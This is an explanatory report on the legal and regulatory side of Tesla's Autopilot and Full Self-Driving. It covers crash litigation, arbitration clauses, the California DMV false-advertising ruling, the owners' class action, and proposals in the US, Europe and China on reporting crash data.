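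A settlement isn't an admission of fault. Tesla may pay to avoid legal costs or an unpredictable jury, and a family may prefer a guaranteed payment to several more years in court. But a settlement also means there is no public trial. Documents the two sides exchange beforehand usually stay private unless someone files them with the court or shows them to a jury, so the next family has to request much the same material again. Tesla's employees explained the missing crash file on the witness stand because the Miami case went to trial.

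How much information the public loses when a case settles depends on who else investigated the crash. The NTSB had published a detailed report on Huang's crash four years before the settlement, so a trial might have added mostly internal Tesla documents and testimony. There seems to be no comparable report on the Maldonado or Mendoza crashes.

### Drivers in criminal court

Prosecutors can charge a driver regardless of how a civil jury might judge the car. The best-known case began on December 29, 2019, when a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people in it, Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. The Associated Press reported that this appeared to be the first felony prosecution in the US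 of a driver using a widely available partial automation system.

A Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the wheel, but that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. The driver pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation. Satisfying the car's check for a hand on the wheel didn't protect him from a conviction, because a driver using a Level 2 system still has the legal duty to drive.

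A car maker can be liable even when the driver is guilty, since more than one party can cause a crash. Prosecutors charged the driver in the Katy, Texas, crash with manslaughter, and Martha Avila's family sued him and Tesla over her death. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family alleges a defective driver-assistance design. On the facts known so far, their case against Tesla looks harder to win than the Miami one, because the Katy driver overrode the system, while McGee's car kept steering itself.

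## What do customers agree to, and what were they told?

Martha Avila's family can take their claim against Tesla to a jury because Avila never agreed to anything with the company. A Tesla owner hurt in the same kind of crash may have to go to a private arbitrator instead, under terms they accepted when they ordered the car.

### The order agreement

Americans who buy a Tesla accept the company's *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*, a five-page contract that includes an agreement to arbitrate disputes. A buyer with a complaint first sends Tesla a written notice. If they can't resolve it within 60 days, a single arbitrator decides the dispute under the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body. The buyer gives up the right to have a judge or jury decide any dispute about "any aspect of the relationship" with Tesla, including older claims about Tesla's statements on its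 products. The arbitrator can't hear class actions or combine several owners' claims without everyone's consent.

The arbitration agreement is reasonable for a small dispute, because Tesla pays the AAA's fees, the hearing takes place where the buyer lives, and the buyer can choose small claims court instead. It is worse for a dispute about a crash, because arbitration is private and the two sides usually exchange fewer documents. The public knows how Tesla mislaid the Key Largo crash file because that case was in open court.

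Buyers can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of signing. They can email a complaint, but to opt out they have to mail a letter with their name and Vehicle Identification Number (VIN) to a P.O. box in Fremont, California. In *Questions regarding opting out of Arbitration*, a thread on an owners' forum, a buyer asked what to do if Tesla hadn't assigned the car a VIN within the 30 days. The agreement doesn't cover that situation.

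Three other clauses affect safety or later claims:

- **Earlier statements.** The written terms supersede any "oral statements" or "representations" about the car. A salesperson's promise, or one of Elon Musk's, is therefore not part of the contract. Buyers can generally still sue over false advertising, because those claims don't depend on the contract.
- **Liability.** Tesla excludes "consequential" damages and limits the buyer's remedy under the agreement to the order fee, deposit and transport fee. An injured owner could probably still claim more, since under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, courts presume such limits are unfair when a consumer product injures someone.
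- **Old hardware.** After the warranty ends, Tesla may stop providing software updates and won't pay to upgrade a car that can't run them. In a recall, federal law still requires Tesla to provide a remedy.

### The FSD terms

A customer who subscribes to Full Self-Driving (Supervised) accepts a second contract, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscription Agreement*.

| | Order agreement | FSD subscription |
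|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The buyer | The subscriber "and any other drivers" of the car |
| The most Tesla will reimburse | Order fee, deposit and transport fee | One monthly payment |
| Who pays for arbitration | Tesla pays the AAA's fees | The subscriber pays the filing fee, and Tesla refunds it if the subscriber wins any claim |
| How to opt out | A letter within 30 days | Another letter within 30 days |

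An owner who opted out of arbitration when buying the car seems to need to send another opt-out letter after subscribing to FSD, because the subscription has its own arbitration clause that covers any dispute with Tesla and earlier claims. More owners will need to do this now that new Teslas in the US no longer come with Autosteer and drivers who want lane keeping have to subscribe.

The driver is "always responsible" for operating the car safely, and for speeding and other traffic violations even while FSD is on. Those violations include running red lights, which NHTSA is investigating in cars using FSD.

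Subscribers also promise to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the cabin camera can see the driver clearly, FSD checks mainly where the driver is looking, so someone watching the road with their hands in their lap could break the agreement for miles without a warning. Tesla's equivalent clause for the United Arab Emirates requires eyes on the road but doesn't mention hands.

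Tesla also writes in its American terms that activating and using FSD's features depends on "reliability far in excess of human drivers", as shown by billions of miles of experience, and on regulatory approval. But subscribers can use FSD as soon as they pay, so they could reasonably conclude that it is already that reliable, although Tesla tells them in the next paragraph that it doesn't make the car autonomous.

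### Who is bound by the terms

Arbitration depends on consent, so courts generally can't impose it on someone who never agreed to it. A pedestrian, a driver in another car or a person sitting at home can sue Tesla before a jury, as the Key Largo victims did. A passenger in a friend's Tesla usually can too.

Tesla intends some of its terms to bind people who may never have seen them, such as anyone who borrows a car covered by the FSD agreement. Under Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which apply to its rides with a safety driver, everyone in the car agrees to the terms by using it, including passengers who didn't request the ride. A court might not enforce this against a passenger who never opened the app, because American judges usually ask whether a person had fair notice of the terms and did something to accept them.

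Courts have enforced the clause against buyers. In June 2025 a judge in Orange County, California, sent Hugo Jarquin, who bought a Model Y in 2023, to arbitration, according to Daily Journal's *Court rules Tesla arbitration agreement valid despite consumer protection claims* (2025). But Tesla has to justify each request for arbitration. In Ventura County Superior Court's *Saeed Arjomand Bigdeli vs Tesla, Inc*, Tesla argued that car sales necessarily involve interstate commerce, but did not convince the court. The court noted that neither of the cases it examined contained the words Tesla had quoted from them.

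The terms haven't kept every owner's claim out of court. Walter Huang and Jeremy Banner died in their own Teslas, and both families sued in court. The terms also don't stop an owner from complaining to NHTSA.

### Consent to data collection

Both contracts incorporate Tesla's privacy policy, so a customer who accepts either one also accepts the policy, even without opening it. Tesla can use its connection to the car to collect data and, if the buyer defaults, to locate the car and disable it.

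In November 2021, Electrek (2021) reported that Tesla had added a sentence to the warning drivers accepted before installing FSD Beta. Drivers now agreed to let Tesla collect images from the outside cameras and the cabin camera after a crash or other serious safety risk, and link them to the car's VIN. Electrek said Tesla had previously needed the driver's permission to connect footage to a particular car. It thought Tesla wanted evidence in case drivers blamed FSD for a crash.

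That seems likely, though the same footage could also show that the driver was right. However, neither contract itself promises owners a copy of the footage or the Autopilot logs after a crash. The Philippine edition of Tesla's *Terms of Use* lists data, along with driver assistance software and models, as Tesla's intellectual property.

### The testers' confidentiality agreement

Tesla once had early FSD Beta testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. It restricted what they could share with the media, and Tesla asked them to be selective about what they posted online.

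In October 2021 NHTSA, which depends on owners' complaints to find defects, wrote to Tesla that terms in the agreement that might discourage testers from reporting safety concerns were unacceptable. It said that even limits on public posts made it harder for the agency to learn about problems. Musk had suggested in September that the agreement probably wasn't necessary, and Tesla dropped it that autumn as it gave more drivers access to the software.

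It is unknown whether the agreement kept any tester from reporting a problem. Many testers posted videos of FSD's mistakes anyway. The current subscription terms contain no such restriction.

### California's case against the names

Tesla's contracts describe a system that needs constant supervision, but its advertising has often described something more capable. In July 2022 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. Its *Accusation* (2022) objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to two passages on Tesla's website. In one, Tesla wrote that its system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". In the other, it described a car whose owner only had to get in and name a destination, or say nothing and let the car find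 one in their calendar.

Tesla had also published a disclaimer that the current features needed supervision. The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the advertising and therefore "does not cure the violation".

At a hearing in June 2024 on the California DMV's false advertising claims, Tesla said it had told customers many times that they had to supervise the car, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). It also said "capability" meant that the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could. Judge Juliet Cox, who hears cases for state agencies, let the DMV present its evidence, and a five-day hearing followed in July 2025. Six days before it began, Tesla said its car "literally drives you anywhere with supervised full self-driving" in a social media post quoted by International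 Policy Digest.

According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the administrative judge ruled against Tesla on both names, but for different reasons. The judge found "Autopilot" ambiguous rather than clearly false, and said a reasonable person could think the system didn't need their constant attention. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", and rejected Tesla's argument about future capability because Tesla had written in the present tense.

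The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the California DMV announced in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that it had adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD.

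Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. In February 2026, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it wouldn't suspend either license.

Tesla has asked a Los Angeles court to vacate a California DMV order that the company said "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Tesla mainly argues that the DMV never proved that the names confused consumers about whether the cars needed a driver, and that the agency had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. The DMV's earlier knowledge of the names may help Tesla legally, but it has no bearing on whether they misled anyone.

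A poll Tesla commissioned for the case weakens its position on whether the names confuse buyers. About a third of buyers were at least partly confused, according to Electrek, which is hostile to Tesla on this subject. Tesla can fairly reply that about two thirds weren't. The court doesn't appear to have ruled.

### The owners' class action

The DMV case concerned what Tesla's advertising implied about its cars at the time, while owners are suing in federal court over what Tesla promised the cars would be able to do later.

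In early 2017 Thomas LoSavio paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for Full Self-Driving in a new Model S. He says he relied on Tesla's statement that its cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" and on Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country. Tesla has since replaced the cars' computer more than once. In 2024 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the older computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving, and that this would be "painful and difficult".

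LoSavio's lawyers also wanted to sue on behalf of other customers. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed this for only some of the Californians who had paid for FSD, in the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Tesla's arbitration clause largely determined who could join.

| When the customer paid for FSD | Included in Judge Lin's classes? |
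|---|---|
| October 20, 2016, to May 19, 2017 | Yes, because no arbitration agreement applied |
| May 19, 2017, to July 31, 2024, and opted out of arbitration | Yes |
| The same period, without opting out | No |
| After July 31, 2024 | No, because Tesla removed the hardware statement from its website that August |

The court had already sent one group of the original plaintiffs to arbitration. If two people bought the same car on the same day after reading the same web page, and one of them mailed a letter opting out of arbitration, only that person could join the class.

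Tesla argued that its disclaimers had told buyers the truth. Judge Lin disagreed because the manuals and contracts described what the car could do at the time, while the hardware statement described what it could do later, so a customer could believe both. In the DMV case, Tesla instead told the administrative judge that "capability" was a statement about the future, but the owners say the cars never gained that capability.

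Tesla also disputed that most buyers had seen the statement. In December 2019, more than 11 million people visited its website, but only about 14,000 visited the Autopilot page. Judge Lin thought these figures were weak evidence of what FSD buyers saw, because those buyers were a small fraction of the visitors. Tesla has no independent dealers and doesn't run traditional advertising, so its website was the main place to read about a package that cost thousands of dollars.

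On October 16, 2026, three appeals judges threw out her order. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), they held that the case raised too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying. They didn't decide whether Tesla's statements were false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the owners have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider.

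If the ruling stands, owners who opted out of arbitration will also have to pursue their claims one at a time. Judge Lin had noted that few would do so, because each had lost relatively little and lawsuits are expensive. Small claims court is still open to them and may now be the most practical choice.

In June 2026 Gizmodo reported, citing Electrek, that FSD purchase agreements from 2016 to early 2024 now included the word "supervised" in owners' accounts, and that some owners could no longer open the originals. One of them, Oliver Abcarius, found his 2019 agreement under the new name while preparing a refund claim. A changed database label could explain the new name, but an owner who wants to prove what Tesla sold in 2019 needs the original document.

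Investors have done no better. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025) rejected their claim that Musk had misrepresented the technology. It held that calling the system "capable of zero intervention drives" didn't suggest that Tesla had already achieved full autonomy. The ruling is consistent with the DMV's finding, because the investors had to show that specific statements were false when Musk made them, while the DMV only had to show that the advertising was misleading.

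### How Ford's terms compare

Ford's customers usually buy from independent dealers, so their purchase contract is with the dealer. That makes it harder for Ford to require arbitration. In July 2025 the California Supreme Court held that Ford couldn't use the arbitration clauses in dealers' contracts to keep owners' warranty claims out of court. Tesla sells directly to its customers, so it is a party to every order agreement.

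Drivers using BlueCruise hands-free must still watch the road, and Ford's camera checks that they do, so the written rule and the car's check match better than they do with FSD. The name "BlueCruise" also implies less automation than "Full Self-Driving".

Ford's owner's manual didn't mention that, at highway speeds, the cruise control isn't designed to slow for a stopped car that it hasn't detected moving. A driver in San Antonio who had read every page still wouldn't have known that his car was unlikely to brake for the Honda stopped in his lane.

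### Is a clear warning enough?

Tesla argues that it repeatedly tells drivers what the system can't do. Besides the contract and the manual, first-time users had to click through a pop-up warning that FSD "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", according to InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*. George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash, knew that his car wasn't self-driving, and the Los Angeles jurors who rejected Justine Hsu's claim thought Tesla's warnings were clear. On this view, an adult who has read or clicked past these warnings is responsible for what happens next.

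One objection is that the name reaches far more people than the warning does. The buyer sees the pop-up once. Relatives who borrow the car may never see it, though they have probably heard the words "Full Self-Driving" many times. Even an uncommon misunderstanding can matter. If 1 percent of the drivers in a fleet of three million cars thought the car could drive itself, that would be 30,000 cars.

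Tesla also still advertises the system in ways that are in tension with its warnings. Its US page says FSD can drive customers' cars "almost anywhere" under their supervision, shortly before explaining that it doesn't replace the driver. In a 2019 letter to the DMV, consumer groups argued that buyers who believed Tesla's marketing would probably use Autopilot differently (Center for Auto Safety, 2019). That is plausible, but the letter doesn't measure the effect, and nobody seems to have shown that drivers who misunderstand the name crash more often.

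The two sides are partly answering different questions. A clear warning is good evidence of what the driver agreed to do, and it should count against a driver who sues over his own crash, but it is much weaker evidence of what he expects the car to do. McGee could have passed a written test on Autopilot's limits and still thought of it as a "copilot" that would stop for a parked car. Edmunds wrote that Tesla was trusting drivers to read and follow an early FSD disclaimer, and that drivers' behavior so far hadn't earned that trust.

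Tesla loses little by changing the name. It dropped "Full Self-Driving" in Europe to help win approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), and dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing within two months. A plainer American name would probably help some drivers, mainly new ones, but it wouldn't do much about the trust that builds up over months of uneventful driving. The Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia weren't watching the road, even though their system had a modest name.

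## What rules could make crash data more open?

Outsiders need crash data to judge whether a system is safe. Under current US rules, NHTSA never learns of many crashes, and the public can read little about most of those it does learn of. Most current proposals for changing this date from spring 2026. In April, after its report on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB sent letters to the regulators and Ford. NHTSA had meanwhile invited comments on collecting crash reports under its Standing General Order for another three years. It received fourteen, four from one person, and responded in May by leaving the order unchanged.

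### Cars that report their own crashes

NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require every new car capable of Level 2 driving to have a telematics system that notifies the maker after a crash covered by the order.

This would address the main difference between Tesla, which learns of most crashes from its cars, and Ford, which mostly waits for someone to call. Ford would probably have known about the Philadelphia crash that night instead of 32 days later. Counts from different makers would also be easier to compare, because they would all learn of crashes in the same way.

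The signal would still miss some crashes. A car can detect that its airbag has fired, but not that a passenger went to a hospital an hour later, and it may barely register hitting a pedestrian. The requirement would also cover only new cars, so crashes in older ones would go unreported for many years. Owners would find it harder to stop their cars from sending data to the maker, and some would mind.

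### Recording what the automation was doing

The NTSB also wants NHTSA to amend Part 563, the rule on event data recorders, so that new Level 2 cars record more about their driver-assistance systems. The data would show whether the system was available, whether it was on or had been prevented from turning on, what alerts it gave, and any faults in it or in related systems such as emergency braking.

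Storing Autopilot's status and alerts in the event data recorder would help victims. Part 563 already requires makers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, and under federal law the data belongs to the car's owner. An owner could therefore find out whether Autosteer was on without asking Tesla, and so could police with a warrant. In the Key Largo case, such a recorder would have shown investigators in 2019 that Autopilot was engaged and that its only alert came less than two seconds before impact, but it wouldn't have replaced the missing file.

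The new recommendations replace three from 2017, which the NTSB closed as "Unacceptable Action". One of the three asked NHTSA to make companies report the miles people drove with these systems on, which are needed to calculate crash rates from crash counts. None of the new recommendations asks for this.

Even if NHTSA agrees, the change could take years. In its most recent decision on Part 563, the agency gave makers until 2031 to finish switching to longer recordings.

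### Standards for the systems themselves

The NTSB wants binding rules for driver monitoring in new Level 2 cars. The systems would have to add up short glances away from the road, distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight, and time alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. The NTSB found Ford's system weak in all three areas.

For the rest of the system, it asked the Department of Transportation only for guidelines on matters such as maximum speeds, design for driver engagement, and keeping emergency braking on whenever the automation is on. Car makers can ignore guidelines, as Tesla largely ignored the NTSB's 2017 recommendations. A measurable standard would do more for openness, because a laboratory could buy a car and test it without needing anyone's crash files.

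The NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, or by mid-July. NHTSA hadn't responded when Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) came out in June, and no reply from NHTSA or Ford seems to have become public since.

### Should crash narratives be public?

The consumer group Consumer Reports (2026) supported renewing the order but objected to what makers can hide. It accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but wants "a heavy presumption of transparency" for accounts of what happened in a crash on a public road, with secrecy as a rare exception.

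In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA replied that federal law and its own regulations prevent it from sharing the withheld information, even with state governments. The transportation departments of Virginia and Texas, which both commented on the order, see the same redacted spreadsheets as everyone else. The agency said it would keep reviewing makers' confidentiality claims in case it can release more.

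The law limits what NHTSA can publish, and in March a judge allowed it to withhold Tesla's narratives. But NHTSA chose to let makers claim confidentiality for the narrative and two other fields. For everything else on the form, it told them in advance that it "will not keep this information confidential". It could presumably amend the order to give the same notice about future narratives, which would make it harder for a company to argue it had expected secrecy. Tesla would probably sue, and might win for narratives that reveal how its software works.

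Makers might also respond by writing less. A rule could address this by splitting the narrative field into a short public account of who hit whom and who was driving, and a confidential part for the engineering. The Robotaxi narratives that Tesla released in May suggest that a maker can write the public part without revealing much about its engineering.

### Should makers have to look for crashes?

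Consumer Reports' second complaint is that a maker has to report only the crashes it has notice of, so a company that doesn't collect the right data has less to report. It proposed that any maker technically able to receive data from its cars, or monitor how they perform, be required to find and report crashes.

NHTSA kept its definition of notice, pointing out that it already covers information from any source and in any form. This doesn't answer the complaint that a maker may never look for information it could have obtained, or may never piece together information it already has, as happened at Ford after the Philadelphia crash.

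The word "capability" in Consumer Reports' proposal is vague. Most new cars have a mobile connection, and it is unclear whether that alone would oblige their makers to build a crash-detection program. The NTSB's version is clearer because it specifies what the car must do, but Consumer Reports' version could cover cars that are already on the road.

The group also cited its January survey, in which 89 percent of Americans said companies should have to report collisions involving their self-driving vehicles. The question was about self-driving cars, so the result is only indirect evidence of what people think about Level 2 systems.

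### Mileage and independent checks

Some commenters wanted NHTSA to collect fleet mileage. The agency answered that its crash-reporting order is "an early-warning mechanism" and isn't meant for scorecards that compare technologies. Collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the reporting burden. Investigators can ask for mileage when they need it, as they did in questioning Tesla about the Autopilot recall.

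The current reporting rules work for NHTSA but not for anyone else. The agency publishes crash counts without mileage, Tesla publishes crash rates that nobody else can check, and buyers must choose between the two. The car makers' association also complains that the reports aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles, but it sees this as a reason to collect less data.

Others asked for independent verification, including third-party checks and tamper-proof digital logs. NHTSA said hardware and software requirements were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that verifying reports would delay them. It also said it compares makers' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. Delay is a good reason not to verify a crash before the maker reports it, but it isn't much of a reason against auditing a sample afterward. The one known audit, of Tesla's late reports, has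 yet to produce a public result.

NHTSA also turned down requests for reports of near misses and of cases where the automation prevented a crash. Near-miss reports would be useful because near misses are far more common than crashes, but each maker would need to decide what counts as one.

### What the car makers want

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the US, asked NHTSA to stop requiring Level 2 crash reports. If NHTSA kept the requirement, the Alliance wanted to report only crashes in which the system was on in the five seconds before impact, instead of 30, and to have five business days to report them instead of five calendar days.

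Its main argument is about workload. Makers have to screen every crash they hear about to see whether the order applies, and hands-on Level 2 systems were available in roughly half of new vehicles in model year 2025. From 2018 to 2022, makers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year under a separate reporting rule.

NHTSA estimates that Level 2 reports and updates take about 8,100 hours a year, or roughly four full-time jobs across the industry. This leaves out screening, as the association points out. But if screening each of those 18,000 claims took an hour, it would add only about nine full-time jobs in an industry that sells nearly 16 million vehicles a year in the US.

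The association also argued that NHTSA would still have owner complaints and the reports car makers file under other rules. NHTSA replied that the Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. The Autopilot case, which drew heavily on those reports, supports the agency's point. NHTSA also kept the 30-second window and still counts deadlines in calendar days, saying companies can file early to avoid weekends.

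The association argues more convincingly that a reporting system covering most new cars should come from a regulation open to public comment, not from an order that NHTSA issues by itself.

### Turning the order into a regulation

NHTSA says it plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a regulation. A regulation would be more durable than the order, which expires in April 2028 and which the agency can amend without the usual public process. It could also be weaker, depending on what NHTSA puts in it.

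The plan is already behind schedule. While the order's old one-day deadline was still in force, the law firm Honigman reported that NHTSA would publish a proposal that November. The agency was then considering whether to widen the range of reportable incidents and require makers to report fleet numbers and miles traveled, information it declined to collect in May 2026.

The regulation was still on the Transportation Department's list of planned rules in July, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda*. NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a proposal since. The department is working mostly on rules to accommodate driverless cars, and the administration wants agencies to cut ten regulations for each new one, so broader reporting requirements look unlikely for now.

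Other ways to open up crash data look no more promising. In June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary program for overseeing driverless vehicles. Companies had suggested that few would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary program was too weak. Judging by Covington's summary of bills in Congress, those bills deal mainly with driverless vehicles, and none would make Level 2 crash reports more open.

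### Europe checks first and publishes little

In Europe, a maker needs approval before it can sell a system, so regulators can demand data before any customer uses it. UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which are Level 2. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation took its five-second window from this regulation. The clause the Alliance quotes requires a maker to notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" of any safety-critical occurrence it becomes aware of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds.

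Europe therefore has the same weakness as the US, since makers can't report crashes they don't know about. With the shorter window, NHTSA would also lose some useful cases, including mode-confusion crashes that happen more than five seconds after the driver cancels Autosteer.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, provisionally approved FSD on April 10, 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. RDW stresses that the driver remains responsible and that the European version can't be compared directly with the American one. Other countries can choose to accept the approval, and in June Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), was still assessing how safe the system would be in Finnish conditions.

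Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. A vote could come on December 15, though two earlier meetings ended without one.

RDW checked more than NHTSA normally does before a system goes on sale. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of tests that RDW ran on tracks and public roads. RDW also checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and its experts reviewed the statistics. They compared European test cars running FSD with recent Teslas that didn't have it, which is a fairer comparison than the one with the average American car.

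But the public can't check RDW's work. RDW says it is as open as the law on approvals allows. Popa reports that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, on grounds of commercial secrecy.

Journalists have obtained some of the correspondence through public records requests. In June, Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) described a November 2024 letter in which Tesla referred RDW to its published safety report. Reuters had found several invalid comparisons behind Tesla's safety claims. The letter doesn't show that RDW relied on the report's figures, and RDW's account suggests it used others. Releasing the sealed review would probably show which figures RDW used.

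The same problem affects the data reported since the approval. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that RDW had counted 24 million kilometers with no relevant incidents by mid-June. By Tesla's figures, manually driven Teslas have a major collision about every 4.2 million kilometers on European highways, which would mean about six over the same distance. The result would be encouraging if RDW's "relevant incidents" include every major collision, but the term could mean something narrower.

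The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, has objected to the approval and the secrecy around it. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) criticized a process in which a committee that meets behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities across the EU based on one country's approval. ETSC also asked RDW whether Regulation 171's monitoring and reporting duties apply to Tesla's system.

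It is also unclear who monitors the system in the other countries. At a meeting on July 1, a Swiss official asked whether RDW would monitor it for countries that accept its approval. RDW answered that if a situation arose in one of them, it would contact that country's authorities, ETSC reports.

ETSC wants crashes with these systems to be handled more like aviation accidents, with independent investigations and public findings, because a software fault affects every car that runs the same software. The US does this for a few crashes through the NTSB. Investigating every crash this way would be too expensive, but Europe could start with the fatal ones.

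The rules may not change quickly. Britain and Japan have asked for a pause in the UN's work on driver assistance while countries gain experience with the systems already allowed, according to Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach*.

### China after the Xiaomi crash

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at a construction zone on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three people. Within days Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. It showed that driver assistance had been on at 116 km/h (72 mph), that the car had warned of an obstacle and begun to slow, and that the driver had then taken over. The car hit the barrier about two to four seconds after the warning.

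As in the Mountain View and Katy crashes, the carmaker published its account of the data long before any full official account. Xiaomi's timeline was unusually detailed, and some of it reflected badly on the car, because two to four seconds is very little time to take over at that speed.

In April China's industry ministry told car makers not to exaggerate what their driver assistance could do, and to make its limits clear. In September it published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, proposed to apply from 2027, with requirements for monitoring drivers and recording data. The US has no binding technical standard of this kind. But China's measures were mainly meant to give regulators more control, and requiring cars to record data doesn't make that data public.

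### Who sees what

| | Regulator | Researchers and the public | Injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Reports of crashes the maker knows about, and more on request | Monthly spreadsheets without most of Tesla's narratives, and NTSB reports on a few crashes | Recorder data if they own the car or a court allows it; the rest mostly by suing |
| Europe (Dutch approval) | The approval file and monthly reports from Tesla | RDW's summaries, and whatever records requests bring out | Owners can ask for some of the car's data under the EU's Data Act; others depend mainly on police and courts |
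| China | Data that makers record and hand over | Mostly what the maker or the authorities choose to release | Largely what the maker or the police provide |

The American public can see more about individual crashes than Europeans can, even though NHTSA checks much less before a driving system goes on sale. None of the three regulatory systems routinely gives a bystander hit by one of these cars the full record of what the software did.
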